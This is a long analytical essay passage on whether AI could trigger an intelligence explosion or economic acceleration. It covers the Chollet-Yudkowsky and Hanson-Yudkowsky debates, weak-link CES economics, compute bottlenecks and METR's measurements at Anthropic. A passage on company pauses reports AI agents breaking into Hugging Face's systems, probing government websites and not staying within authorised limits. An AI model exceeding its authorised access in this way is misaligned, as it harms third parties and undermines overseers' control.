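Yudkowsky answers the 2017 essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He agrees that a mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but denies that it must need a lot. People developed the art of Go over many generations, but AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind, started with only the rules and surpassed all human players after playing against itself for three days.

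Chollet also pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. Yudkowsky replies that all human brains have nearly the same design, so the differences between people reveal little about what a different design could do. For example, studying the cleverest chimpanzees could not have shown that humans would walk on the Moon.

To address bottlenecks, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run at a thousand times normal speed, but who have only computers and cannot do new experiments in physics or biology. Waiting for their programs to run might limit them to 50 times the present rate of progress, which he would still call much faster.

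AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence than Yudkowsky suggests, because a Go program can play out every consequence of a move on its own board. In *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, 2025), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert notes that the systems that most outperform people were trained in settings where the game was the entire world. He describes AI research as much messier. While making a language model called Tülu 3, his team found, without any score to guide them, that a small set of artificial training examples unexpectedly improved its mathematics.

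Yudkowsky also says that a graph of world economic output refutes the idea of linear progress. He is right that growth has not been linear. *AI and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) reports that American growth has stayed at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, long enough at that rate for an economy to grow about 20-fold. If growth had been linear, the percentage would have fallen every decade. But the growth rate has not risen either, even though the number of researchers has risen enormously, so Chollet has a point that science can improve itself for centuries without exploding.

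However, his comparison leaves out the most important link, which is the effect of research progress on the number of researchers. More efficient software would let more AI researchers run at once, whereas a discovery in physics does not produce more physicists.

### Kelly's attack on "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, thinks people who expect a sudden singularity confuse intelligence with work. In The Technium's *Thinkism* (2008), he imagines that a machine smarter than any human appears on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and says "not much" happens the next day.

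"Thinkism" is Kelly's name for the belief that thought alone can solve problems. He argues that no intelligence could learn how cells age just by reading and thinking about every existing paper, because scientists have not yet collected the data that would settle the question. He and, later, Amodei both argue that smarter particle physicists would still need a collider. A computer can run a simulated cell much faster than a real one lives, but researchers still have to check the simulation against real cells, whose processes run at their normal speed.

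Kelly makes a strong case against an instant singularity. He expects a superhuman AI to speed up discovery, perhaps significantly, so he does not rule out a technological acceleration that takes years. His examples also do not apply well to AI research itself, because its experiments run on computers.

He ends by suggesting how society might come to use the word "singularity." In his scenario, the super-AI arrives, but immortality and personal nanotechnology do not follow. Other benefits come instead, which nobody predicted and people take a long time to appreciate. They decide that this was the singularity only when they look back. A transformation of social life could easily happen this way, because people living through a slow change have no particular day on which to notice it.

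### Hanson and Yudkowsky on who would move first

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on their shared blog, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI rapidly improving itself. They disagreed about whether this would be *local*, with one small team or machine leaving everyone else behind, or spread across the economy.

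Hanson begins by imagining a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep improving them in secret until it can enter and dominate most industries. Groups of tools do improve one another in this way, but the gains usually run out quickly. He says at most three such bursts of improvement in history have made a large, lasting change to the world economy's growth rate.

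Hanson's real example is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better tools for building tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, years before almost anyone else understood their importance. Yet the team did not become spectacularly productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubts that a trip to the future to see modern software would have helped the team much. A useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and these insights usually come from a big community of makers and users.

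Hanson argues that one competitor can pull further ahead when early wins make later ones easier and when quality depends on a few crucial choices. Leads are smaller when firms buy from one another, share standards or leak information. He thinks information leaks are the main reason the first farmers and industrialists displaced others less completely than the earliest form of life did.

Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thinks this explains why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. The mouse helped Engelbart's engineers edit text but did not improve the brains they used to invent things. An AI system that improved its own design would become better at inventing.

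Hanson has since added to his case. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he argues that systems with more parts improve more smoothly, so the world economy should improve most smoothly of all. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he cites research on innovation finding that most progress comes from many small advances, with a few bigger ones occasionally. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces 15 of his arguments against a local explosion, including that the overall design of AI systems had mattered only modestly in 60 years of research and that a few geniuses do not produce most progress. A reader complained that the works Hanson cites are less conclusive than his sentences suggest, and Muehlhauser agreed.

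The development of language models partly supports both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Several companies have built systems of similar ability, mostly from published ideas and an enormous amount of patient work on data, as Hanson would expect. But they used one general method that works for essays, code and mathematics, which fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on a few powerful ideas better than it fits a picture of intelligence as thousands of separate skills.

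Even if Hanson is right on every point, a singularity could still happen. He has modelled a world economy that doubles within months. His arguments make it less likely that one team could get far ahead of everyone else, but they do little to rule out the leading AI companies all speeding up together while hospitals and building firms carry on as before.

### Weak links

Economists have studied more exactly whether one fast-moving field can speed up the rest of the economy. In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out the conditions under which automation could make growth accelerate or even explode, and showed how it could fail to do so. Growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on the tasks that are essential and hard to improve. Farming, for example, became far more productive in the twentieth century, and partly for that reason it is now a very small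 part of a rich economy.

Charles Jones calls the hard, essential tasks "weak links". He points out that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Weak links can be described with a *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) production function, which combines two inputs:

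Y = [s·X^ρ + (1−s)·Z^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, X is the input that AI multiplies, and Z is everything else. If we measure both inputs so that they start at 1, output also starts at 1. The share of spending that goes to X at the start is s. The exponent ρ (rho) describes how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is 1, they are perfect substitutes. If ρ is below 0, they are complements, and output needs some of each.

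Suppose ρ is below 0, and X grows without limit while Z stays at 1. A huge number raised to a negative power is almost zero, so the term with X in it disappears. Output then approaches

Y = (1−s)^(1/ρ)

and can never rise above it, however large X becomes.

Jones and his Stanford colleague Chris Tonetti use software as an example. It makes up about 2 percent of American GDP, so s = 0.02. If ρ = −1, the ceiling is 1/0.98, or about 1.02. An unlimited supply of today's software would make the country only about 2 percent richer, which is roughly one ordinary year of growth. The first doubling of the supply would produce half of that gain.

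When ρ is −1, this is the same arithmetic as for a project with unavoidable delays. The gain depends heavily on ρ. It would be 4 percent at −0.5 and 22 percent at −0.1, with no ceiling at 0 or above. The same formula gives a ceiling for AI research on a fixed supply of compute, if thinking and compute are complements.

The obvious reply is that s will not stay at 0.02, because AI keeps learning new tasks and each one moves from Z to X. The table shows the ceiling on output for different values of s, with ρ still at −1. In the last column, people whose tasks AI has taken over move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as anyone else.

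| Share of tasks AI can do without limit | Ceiling if nobody changes jobs | Ceiling if freed workers take over the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| 50 percent | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90 percent | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99 percent | 100 times | 10,000 times |

So the reply is correct, but most of the gain comes when the last tasks are automated. AI that could do half of all tasks perfectly would only double output, or quadruple it if everyone retrained successfully. An earlier version of Jones's paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), argues that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains.

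Jones thinks it is distinctly possible that growth will accelerate. He and Tonetti modeled the economy as a collection of tasks and found that automation accounted for about half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). They then used the same model to simulate the effects of AI.

Readers of this work disagree about the timing. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reads this work as showing that AI will have only modest effects on growth for at least a decade or two. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), written after a talk by Jones, finds much of his argument sensible but expects considerably faster growth than in his main scenarios. The timing depends largely on how soon AI and robots can do the last and hardest tasks, which a production function cannot predict.

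AI might badly disrupt social life years before it brings most of its economic benefits. Jones notes that breaking a single link is enough to break a chain, so AI that was superhuman only at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### The gap between invention and use

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer an explanation for why the links take so long to improve. They distinguish inventing a method from developing products that use it, and both from adoption, in which people and organisations start using the products and rearrange their work around them. Each step has its own pace, and AI speeds up mainly the first two.

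People who hold this view usually compare AI to electricity. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories didn't get most of their productivity gains from electric motors until the 1920s. Owners who merely replaced a steam engine with one large motor gained little. To gain more, they had to give each machine its own motor, redesign the building around the flow of work and retrain the staff.

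Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust headline figures for adoption. One survey found that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. In a September 2025 update, they explained that by "normal" they do not mean trivial, since electricity was normal in their sense and changed almost everything. They added that making a new model available to millions of people is very different from having them use it, and that few ChatGPT users had been choosing its more capable reasoning models.

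Law and custom can delay the use of a technology that already works. *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, a commentary on the economist's essay, says the biggest obstacles to productivity in some of the largest industries are regulatory, legal and social. Better technology alone would not remove them. For instance, drawing house plans faster does not get more houses built where the council refuses permission.

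Figures from 2026 fit this account fairly well. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, based on answers to the same Census Bureau question. At that rate, AI use would take almost five more years to reach half of all firms. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found faster growth among companies with revenue above $1 billion. Of these, 40 percent were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But only 37 percent of respondents reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as the year before.

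Software development shows the effect of weak links. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. If ρ is −1, we would expect those two increases when coding is a little over a third of the work of producing a release. The rest presumably includes deciding what to build, testing it and getting other people to approve it. The lack of a matching rise in downloads suggests another limit after release, since users have only so much time for new programs.

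All of this evidence is about the wider economy, so it is relevant to a technological acceleration and to social life, but much less to an intelligence explosion. An AI company that uses its own system to improve the next one is both inventor and customer. It does not have to persuade a hospital or rebuild a factory, which helps to explain how Anthropic could automate most of its coding so quickly.

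### Scientists and factories at the Manhattan Project

Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, argues that intelligence is not enough in an autumn 2026 column, published in The Korea Times as *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*. His example is the building of the atomic bomb. He writes that the United States had its own country of geniuses at the Los Alamos laboratory, where Niels Bohr, Richard Feynman and Robert Oppenheimer worked. But the historian Alex Wellerstein calculated that Los Alamos accounted for 4 percent of the project's cost of almost $2 billion, while the plants in Tennessee and Washington that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 percent. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that the bomb had depended on scientists, but that scientists alone could not have produced it.

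A budget is a poor measure of what a project depends on. Los Alamos cost little, yet the plants would have been useless without a design for the bomb, and other scientists had to invent the processes the plants used. The figures do show that the government would have saved little money if the thinking at Los Alamos had been free. The United States also built those enormous plants in about three years, which shows how quickly a determined society can move.

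Mukunda's other historical example gives the fifth position less support. In 1903 Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his aeroplane fell into the Potomac. The Wrights tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, and their aeroplane flew. Mukunda concludes that intelligence is most powerful where feedback is fast and clear, as it is in coding, mathematics and weather forecasting. But the Wrights were two bicycle mechanics who succeeded without waiting for society to change. A small team with a quick way to test ideas could start the age of flight, although it took airports, airlines, fuel supplies and several decades for flight to have large effects.

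### Social limits on AI research itself

An intelligence explosion might start in the same way, inside a few companies with quick feedback, but those companies still need other people's money. Mukunda reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone expect about $760 billion of capital spending this year. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) add this dependence to their model as a feedback loop in which AI raises economic output and the extra output pays for more computers and data. They warn that a shortage of power or capital, or slow economic growth, could limit future compute.

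Slow adoption of AI could hold back AI research by discouraging investment. If most customers saw no effect on their profits for several more years, investors might refuse to pay for the next round of data centres. A software-driven intelligence explosion would not need new data centres, but someone would have to keep the existing ones running and use their capacity for research. Companies also need that capacity for paying customers. Lambert notes that Meta used only 16,000 of its 400,000 AI chips to make its Llama 3 model. He writes in Interconnects that he doubts any company would give AI researchers unrestricted use of billions of dollars' worth of compute, because the leading laboratories are all short of it. But a company would have a strong reason to do so if its managers believed an intelligence explosion was close.

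Governments could stop the process more directly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between AI that *can* do research as cheaply and well as people and AI that actually does it, since regulation might keep people in the job. They think political constraints could substantially slow deployment even after the technical conditions for self-sustaining acceleration exist. Public opinion matters too, because people can object to nearby data centres, which need land, water and electricity.

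For now, U.S. law does little to slow AI. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as a way for the companies to police themselves. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump also promised never to "stifle" AI.

The companies have stopped work themselves, usually after something went wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it later paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In late September it again paused training of its most capable models, a decision the Associated Press linked to incidents in which OpenAI's agents had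 probed American government websites. Days later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These pauses interrupted both AI research and the use of AI. They are short and apply only to the company that makes them. A rival that kept working could catch up, so every company has a reason to restart quickly.

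Short pauses would matter more if AI progress became very fast. If it takes three months to train a new model, a two-week safety review makes each generation take about 15 percent longer. If AI cut the training time to two weeks, the same review would double the time each generation takes. Companies could shorten the review by handing it over to AI systems, but whether they did would depend on how much they, the public and governments trusted those systems to check their own successors.

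## Whether AI research can accelerate on a fixed supply of computing power

Even if a company never stopped for a safety review, its AI researchers might have more ideas than its chips could test. How far a software-driven intelligence explosion could go would then depend on whether good researchers can find ways to make progress with fewer tests.

### Why ideas need testing

AI researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether an idea will work. Suppose a team has an idea for a new way for a neural network to keep track of what it has just read. To test it, the team trains two small models, one with the change and one without, and compares their scores. Many changes make no difference. Others help a small model but not a large one, so the team repeats the test at larger sizes before using the change in a full training run.

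The computing power used for these tests is called *experimental compute*, and it can be most of what a company uses for research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research and development compute for the final training of its models, and the other 90 percent for experiments and other runs that did not directly shape a public product.

AI systems that do research also need chips, so if the supply is fixed, each additional system leaves a little less compute for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

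### How low the ceiling could be

The CES formula from the previous section can describe this kind of research. Here, output is the pace of software progress, X is research labour, and Z is experimental compute, which stays at 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, gives the two inputs equal weight. The ceiling on the pace is then 2^(−1/ρ), so unlimited research labour would double the pace if ρ is −1 and raise it about 30-fold if ρ is −0.2.

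The table shows how many times faster progress becomes as labour increases and compute stays the same.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

A ceiling on how much research can speed up does not necessarily prevent an intelligence explosion. If software efficiency triples every year, it doubles about every seven and a half months. Suppose unlimited research labour arrived tomorrow and raised the pace to the ceiling, but each doubling then reduced the pace by about a quarter because ideas were getting harder to find. With a ceiling of 32 times today's pace, the next six doublings would take about three months. With a ceiling of twice today's pace, they would take just over four years.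 At today's pace, which companies maintain by adding researchers and chips every year, they would take almost four years.

Researchers at Epoch AI have argued that ρ is probably negative. In a passage quoted by Forethought, they admit that they know of no good estimate for AI research, but point out that inputs are often complements in other parts of the economy. They cite a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval, which put the *elasticity of substitution* between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. This elasticity equals 1/(1−ρ), so a value below 1 means that the inputs are complements, and 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch's researchers concluded that a software-driven explosion would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold.

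Davidson is not sure where the tenfold limit comes from, but his own reconstruction also gives a low limit, in which progress never reaches six times its present pace. Estimates of ρ from the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the limit between about 2 and 100 times the present pace.

### Davidson's replies

Davidson doubts that estimates from ordinary industry apply to AI research. They are hard to make even for factories, because the data are poor and many things change at once. They also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion could multiply research labour many thousands of times. These are good reasons to trust the estimates less, but they do not show that the true value of ρ is higher.

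Most of the estimates also measure what happens within about a year. Over longer periods, estimates of ρ are closer to 0. Davidson, following Charles Jones, suggests this may be because businesses invent new ways of working that suit whatever they have in abundance. A manufacturer might need years to do this, but Davidson thinks AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. They could certainly plan the change that quickly, but they would still have to train models to learn whether the new methods produced better ones.

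Industrial estimates measure what happens when a business adds workers, but not what happens when its workers become cleverer or think faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if everyone in the field were as good as its best people. The median answer was six times faster. Eight guesses are weak evidence, although better judgement about which experiments to run would save some compute.

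His most interesting reply is that researchers need compute only to run experiments. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so researchers can run more experiments as the explosion proceeds. A sceptic could answer that only *near-frontier* experiments count, meaning those close in size to the largest training runs. Greater efficiency doesn't allow more of these, because the frontier advances too.

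Davidson has two answers to the sceptic. First, researchers may learn to extrapolate from smaller and smaller tests. Second, the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute over the past ten years, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithms have not improved more slowly. But the number of researchers also grew quickly over those years, which may have made up for the drop in experiments.

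There is also some evidence that small tests miss much of the benefit of better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a language model. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for pretraining about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models, but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm would be useless until a company had enough compute to benefit from it, and software progress would stop soon after the supply of chips stopped growing. But companies that expected more chips every year had little reason to look for algorithms that work well in small training runs. If the supply were fixed, they might look for such algorithms and find some.

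Davidson also finds most of the implied ceilings implausibly low. He thinks trillions of superintelligent researchers could surely make software progress more than ten times as fast, by using smaller experiments, stopping failing experiments early and improving every part of the system. That would put ρ above −0.3. His view is an intuition, formed partly by talking to AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could reasonably defend a low ceiling.

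Finally, Davidson objects that the CES formula treats research as a chain limited by its weakest link. AI systems could try several routes to better software, such as improving scaffolds or generating their own training data, and only one would have to work without much compute.

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, so a shortage of compute would matter little at first and a great deal later. This slightly understates the early effect, because when labour has grown a thousandfold, progress is already three times as fast with a ρ of 0 as with −0.2. He puts the chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold within a year, without more hardware, at between 10 and 40 percent. An intelligence explosion could be much smaller than that, so the chance of one of any size should be higher.

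### What four AI companies bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity using figures on staff, wages, compute and the cost of renting chips at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Three of these companies did not exist for the whole period, so they had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

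Whitfill and Wu measured how much compute per employee rose as wages rose relative to the price of compute. A company that wants the most research for its money will buy more of whatever has become cheaper, to the extent that it can replace something else. If a 1 percent change in relative prices changes compute per employee by more than 1 percent, compute and employees are substitutes, and if the change is smaller, they are complements.

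They first estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour using total research compute, and got 2.58, equivalent to a ρ of about 0.6. At that value, the two are good substitutes, and a fixed supply of compute would put no ceiling on progress. When they instead used the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. An elasticity of 0 would make experiments and labour perfect complements, so adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

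The answers differ because they rely on different prices. Relative to wages, compute became much cheaper, but near-frontier experiments became more expensive because the largest models grew so quickly. Companies spent a growing share of their money on both. Buyers do this when a good substitute gets cheaper, and also when something they cannot replace gets more expensive.

Whitfill and Wu have better data for the first calculation. But taking account of the size of training runs changed the result, which should not have happened if the first calculation described research correctly.

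They also had no yearly figures for experimental compute. A press report said OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. The estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues is that OpenAI used nine times as much compute on experiments and other unreleased runs as on final training that year. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research, but the gap between them shows how little outsiders know about how OpenAI divides its compute.

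Using the wrong ratio would not matter much if the true one had been constant. But assuming a constant ratio also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, which the second calculation is supposed to study, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the result badly wrong. Companies may also have bought more chips simply because they had learned that larger models work better. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

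The answer would greatly affect how long an explosion could last. Whitfill and Wu show that if compute and labour are substitutes, progress keeps accelerating as long as the returns to research effort, r, are above 1. If ρ is exactly 0 and the weights are equal, r has to be above 2, which is higher than the central estimates for any of the three fields in Ho and Whitfill's study. If compute and labour are complements, progress can accelerate indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers alone could have caused an explosion.

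### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues take a different approach, which does not require knowing how labour and compute combine. They ask how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next one, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. AI progress becomes a self-sustaining acceleration if

(returns to research effort) × (response of research effort to AI ability) × (response of AI ability to software efficiency) > 1

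They set the first factor, r, at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third factor by comparing models trained with different amounts of compute, which suggests that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The loop therefore sustains itself if 4.5 extra points are enough to double research effort, or about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching models had made its research 15 percent more productive.

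They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025 alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic's staff said that AI had made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded.

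This estimate could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overstated their gains, and research speeds up less than the staff do because it also needs compute. The survey comes from the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for a different model. The supply of compute also grew throughout the period, so the figure may be higher than it would be on a fixed supply.

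On the other hand, the average would not show a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the gain would be 19 percent per point, well above the threshold. The threshold also depends on r, and would fall to about 9 percent, the same as the estimate, if r were 1.8 instead of 1. The calculation helps organise the evidence, but we cannot use it to say with much confidence which side of the threshold AI companies are on.

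An experiment by METR suggests that buying more AI labour stops helping fairly soon. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Their first improvements were cheap, but they made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent increase in speed, and its returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, and better agents might continue to make progress for longer.

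*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, lists compute among the limits on open-ended self-improvement. But nearly all the papers concern systems that improve against a fixed test, and the survey can't cover work that the leading companies choose not to publish.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing staff and examining data on compute and unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Their report, published on 5 November, found that since October 2025 the company's models had gained points on its own version of the Epoch index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also said Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the previous two, according to Scripps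 News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considers that share very uncertain. People still run the research and use AI mainly as an assistant.

This is the best evidence so far that AI can speed up AI research, but it does not show what would happen on a fixed supply of compute. Anthropic's compute was still growing, though no faster than before. A doubling of the pace is also consistent with most proposed values of ρ. Even with a ρ of −1, enough extra labour would nearly double the pace of progress, though no amount would more than double it.

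Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains than METR measured for the company. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Putting 12 times the labour and 1.9 times the pace into the CES formula with equal weights gives a ρ of about −0.9 and a ceiling only a little above 2. This estimate is too rough to rely on, though a ceiling that low would make a software-driven explosion less likely. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, and the polls describe the newest model, while 1.9 is an average over the previous year.

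METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, compute or data would stop progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks before publication, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". He defended the redactions, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

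The measurement has other weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in those that are harder to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR thinks the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. Anthropic's figure, in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7-fold. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes models Anthropic has not released.

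Progress can also be fast without feeding on itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a threshold for progress that does feed on itself, which resembles the threshold for r. In his basic model, buying more compute speeds up progress without bringing a company closer to the threshold, and a company can cross it before anyone notices an acceleration. To tell whether a company has crossed it, researchers would have to measure how much each gain in ability helps produce the next, and how much harder the next gain has become, over several generations of models. METR's single comparison of two periods is not enough to measure either.

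### The AI Futures Project's update

METR's report changed some forecasts considerably. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published new forecasts in November 2026. Its forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI system that could take over AI research, will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. One of them, Eli Lifland, had previously given a median of about 2030. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

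In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz quotes Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo as saying that METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. If METR is right, AI is speeding up research five months earlier than in their scenario. Mowshowitz agrees that people should expect faster progress, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

These forecasts are mostly about when an intelligence explosion could start if companies keep buying chips. They rely heavily on one report whose best evidence is secret. Even if they are right about 2027, a superhuman AI researcher would still have to test its ideas, and the forecasts do not address how far it could get without new chips.

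### Experiments and data that could settle the question

The most direct test would be to change the amount of either labour or experimental compute and keep the other fixed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could give its teams random amounts of each and compare their progress. This would be expensive, so they also suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both.

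But doubling the labour is too small a change to reveal where the ceiling is. With equal weights, it speeds up research by 41 percent if ρ is 0 and by 40 percent if ρ is −0.2, and no realistic experiment could detect the difference. With a thousand times the labour, progress would be 32 times as fast if ρ is 0 and ten times as fast if ρ is −0.2. A company could not hire that many people for a trial, but it could run that many AI agents on a small research problem. It would have to count the chips running the agents separately from those used for experiments.

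A company could also rerun past research with less compute. It might take a problem its researchers solved last year and give it to AI agents with plenty of time to think but only a tenth of the compute the researchers used for experiments. The agents must not have read about the solution during training, so unpublished discoveries would work best. If the agents found equally good improvements, thinking would have replaced most of the experiments. The company would then need to test the improvements in a large training run, because some might work only in small models.

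Companies could help by publishing figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the training compute of models released since 2024, the number of researchers and engineers, spending on experiments, and spending on AI labour for research. They found no public data on the last of these.

According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI showed in November 2026 how the perplexity of its models after pretraining had improved over time, and called on other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. These figures would be much more useful if they included the compute used for each model, since a company can lower perplexity just by training a larger model on more chips.

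Further measurements like METR's could gradually rule out some of the lower ceilings. If a company's software progress became ten times as fast while its compute grew no faster than before, the value of ρ from American manufacturing would be very hard to defend. If progress stayed at about twice its old pace while AI did a growing share of the research, a ceiling near 2 would start to look likely.

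## Whether skill in code and mathematics carries over to other sciences

METR measured Anthropic's progress mainly on tasks that are easy to check. A company could make a lot of this progress, and even start an intelligence explosion, with AI systems that excelled at AI research but were only moderately useful to a chemist or a doctor. Whether a technological acceleration followed would depend on how far their abilities extended beyond code and mathematics, and on whether other fields had to supply new data first.

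### Why code and mathematics are easy to practise

Language models learned most of what they know from text on the internet. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites a forecast that after 2028 the supply of such text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. In code and mathematics, developers can also train models on *synthetic data*, which AI systems produce. A system attempts a problem many times, a program checks the attempts, and the developers train the system on the ones that succeeded.

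This works because checking an answer is usually much easier than finding it. A computer can run code against a set of tests in seconds. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (July 2026) describes how AI can write many mathematics problems, keep those whose solutions pass the check, and use them as training material for the next model.

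Biologists wait much longer for results than programmers do. If a software test takes one second, one computer can run 86,400 tests a day. If an experiment on cells takes two weeks, a laboratory running a thousand at once gets 26,000 results a year.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

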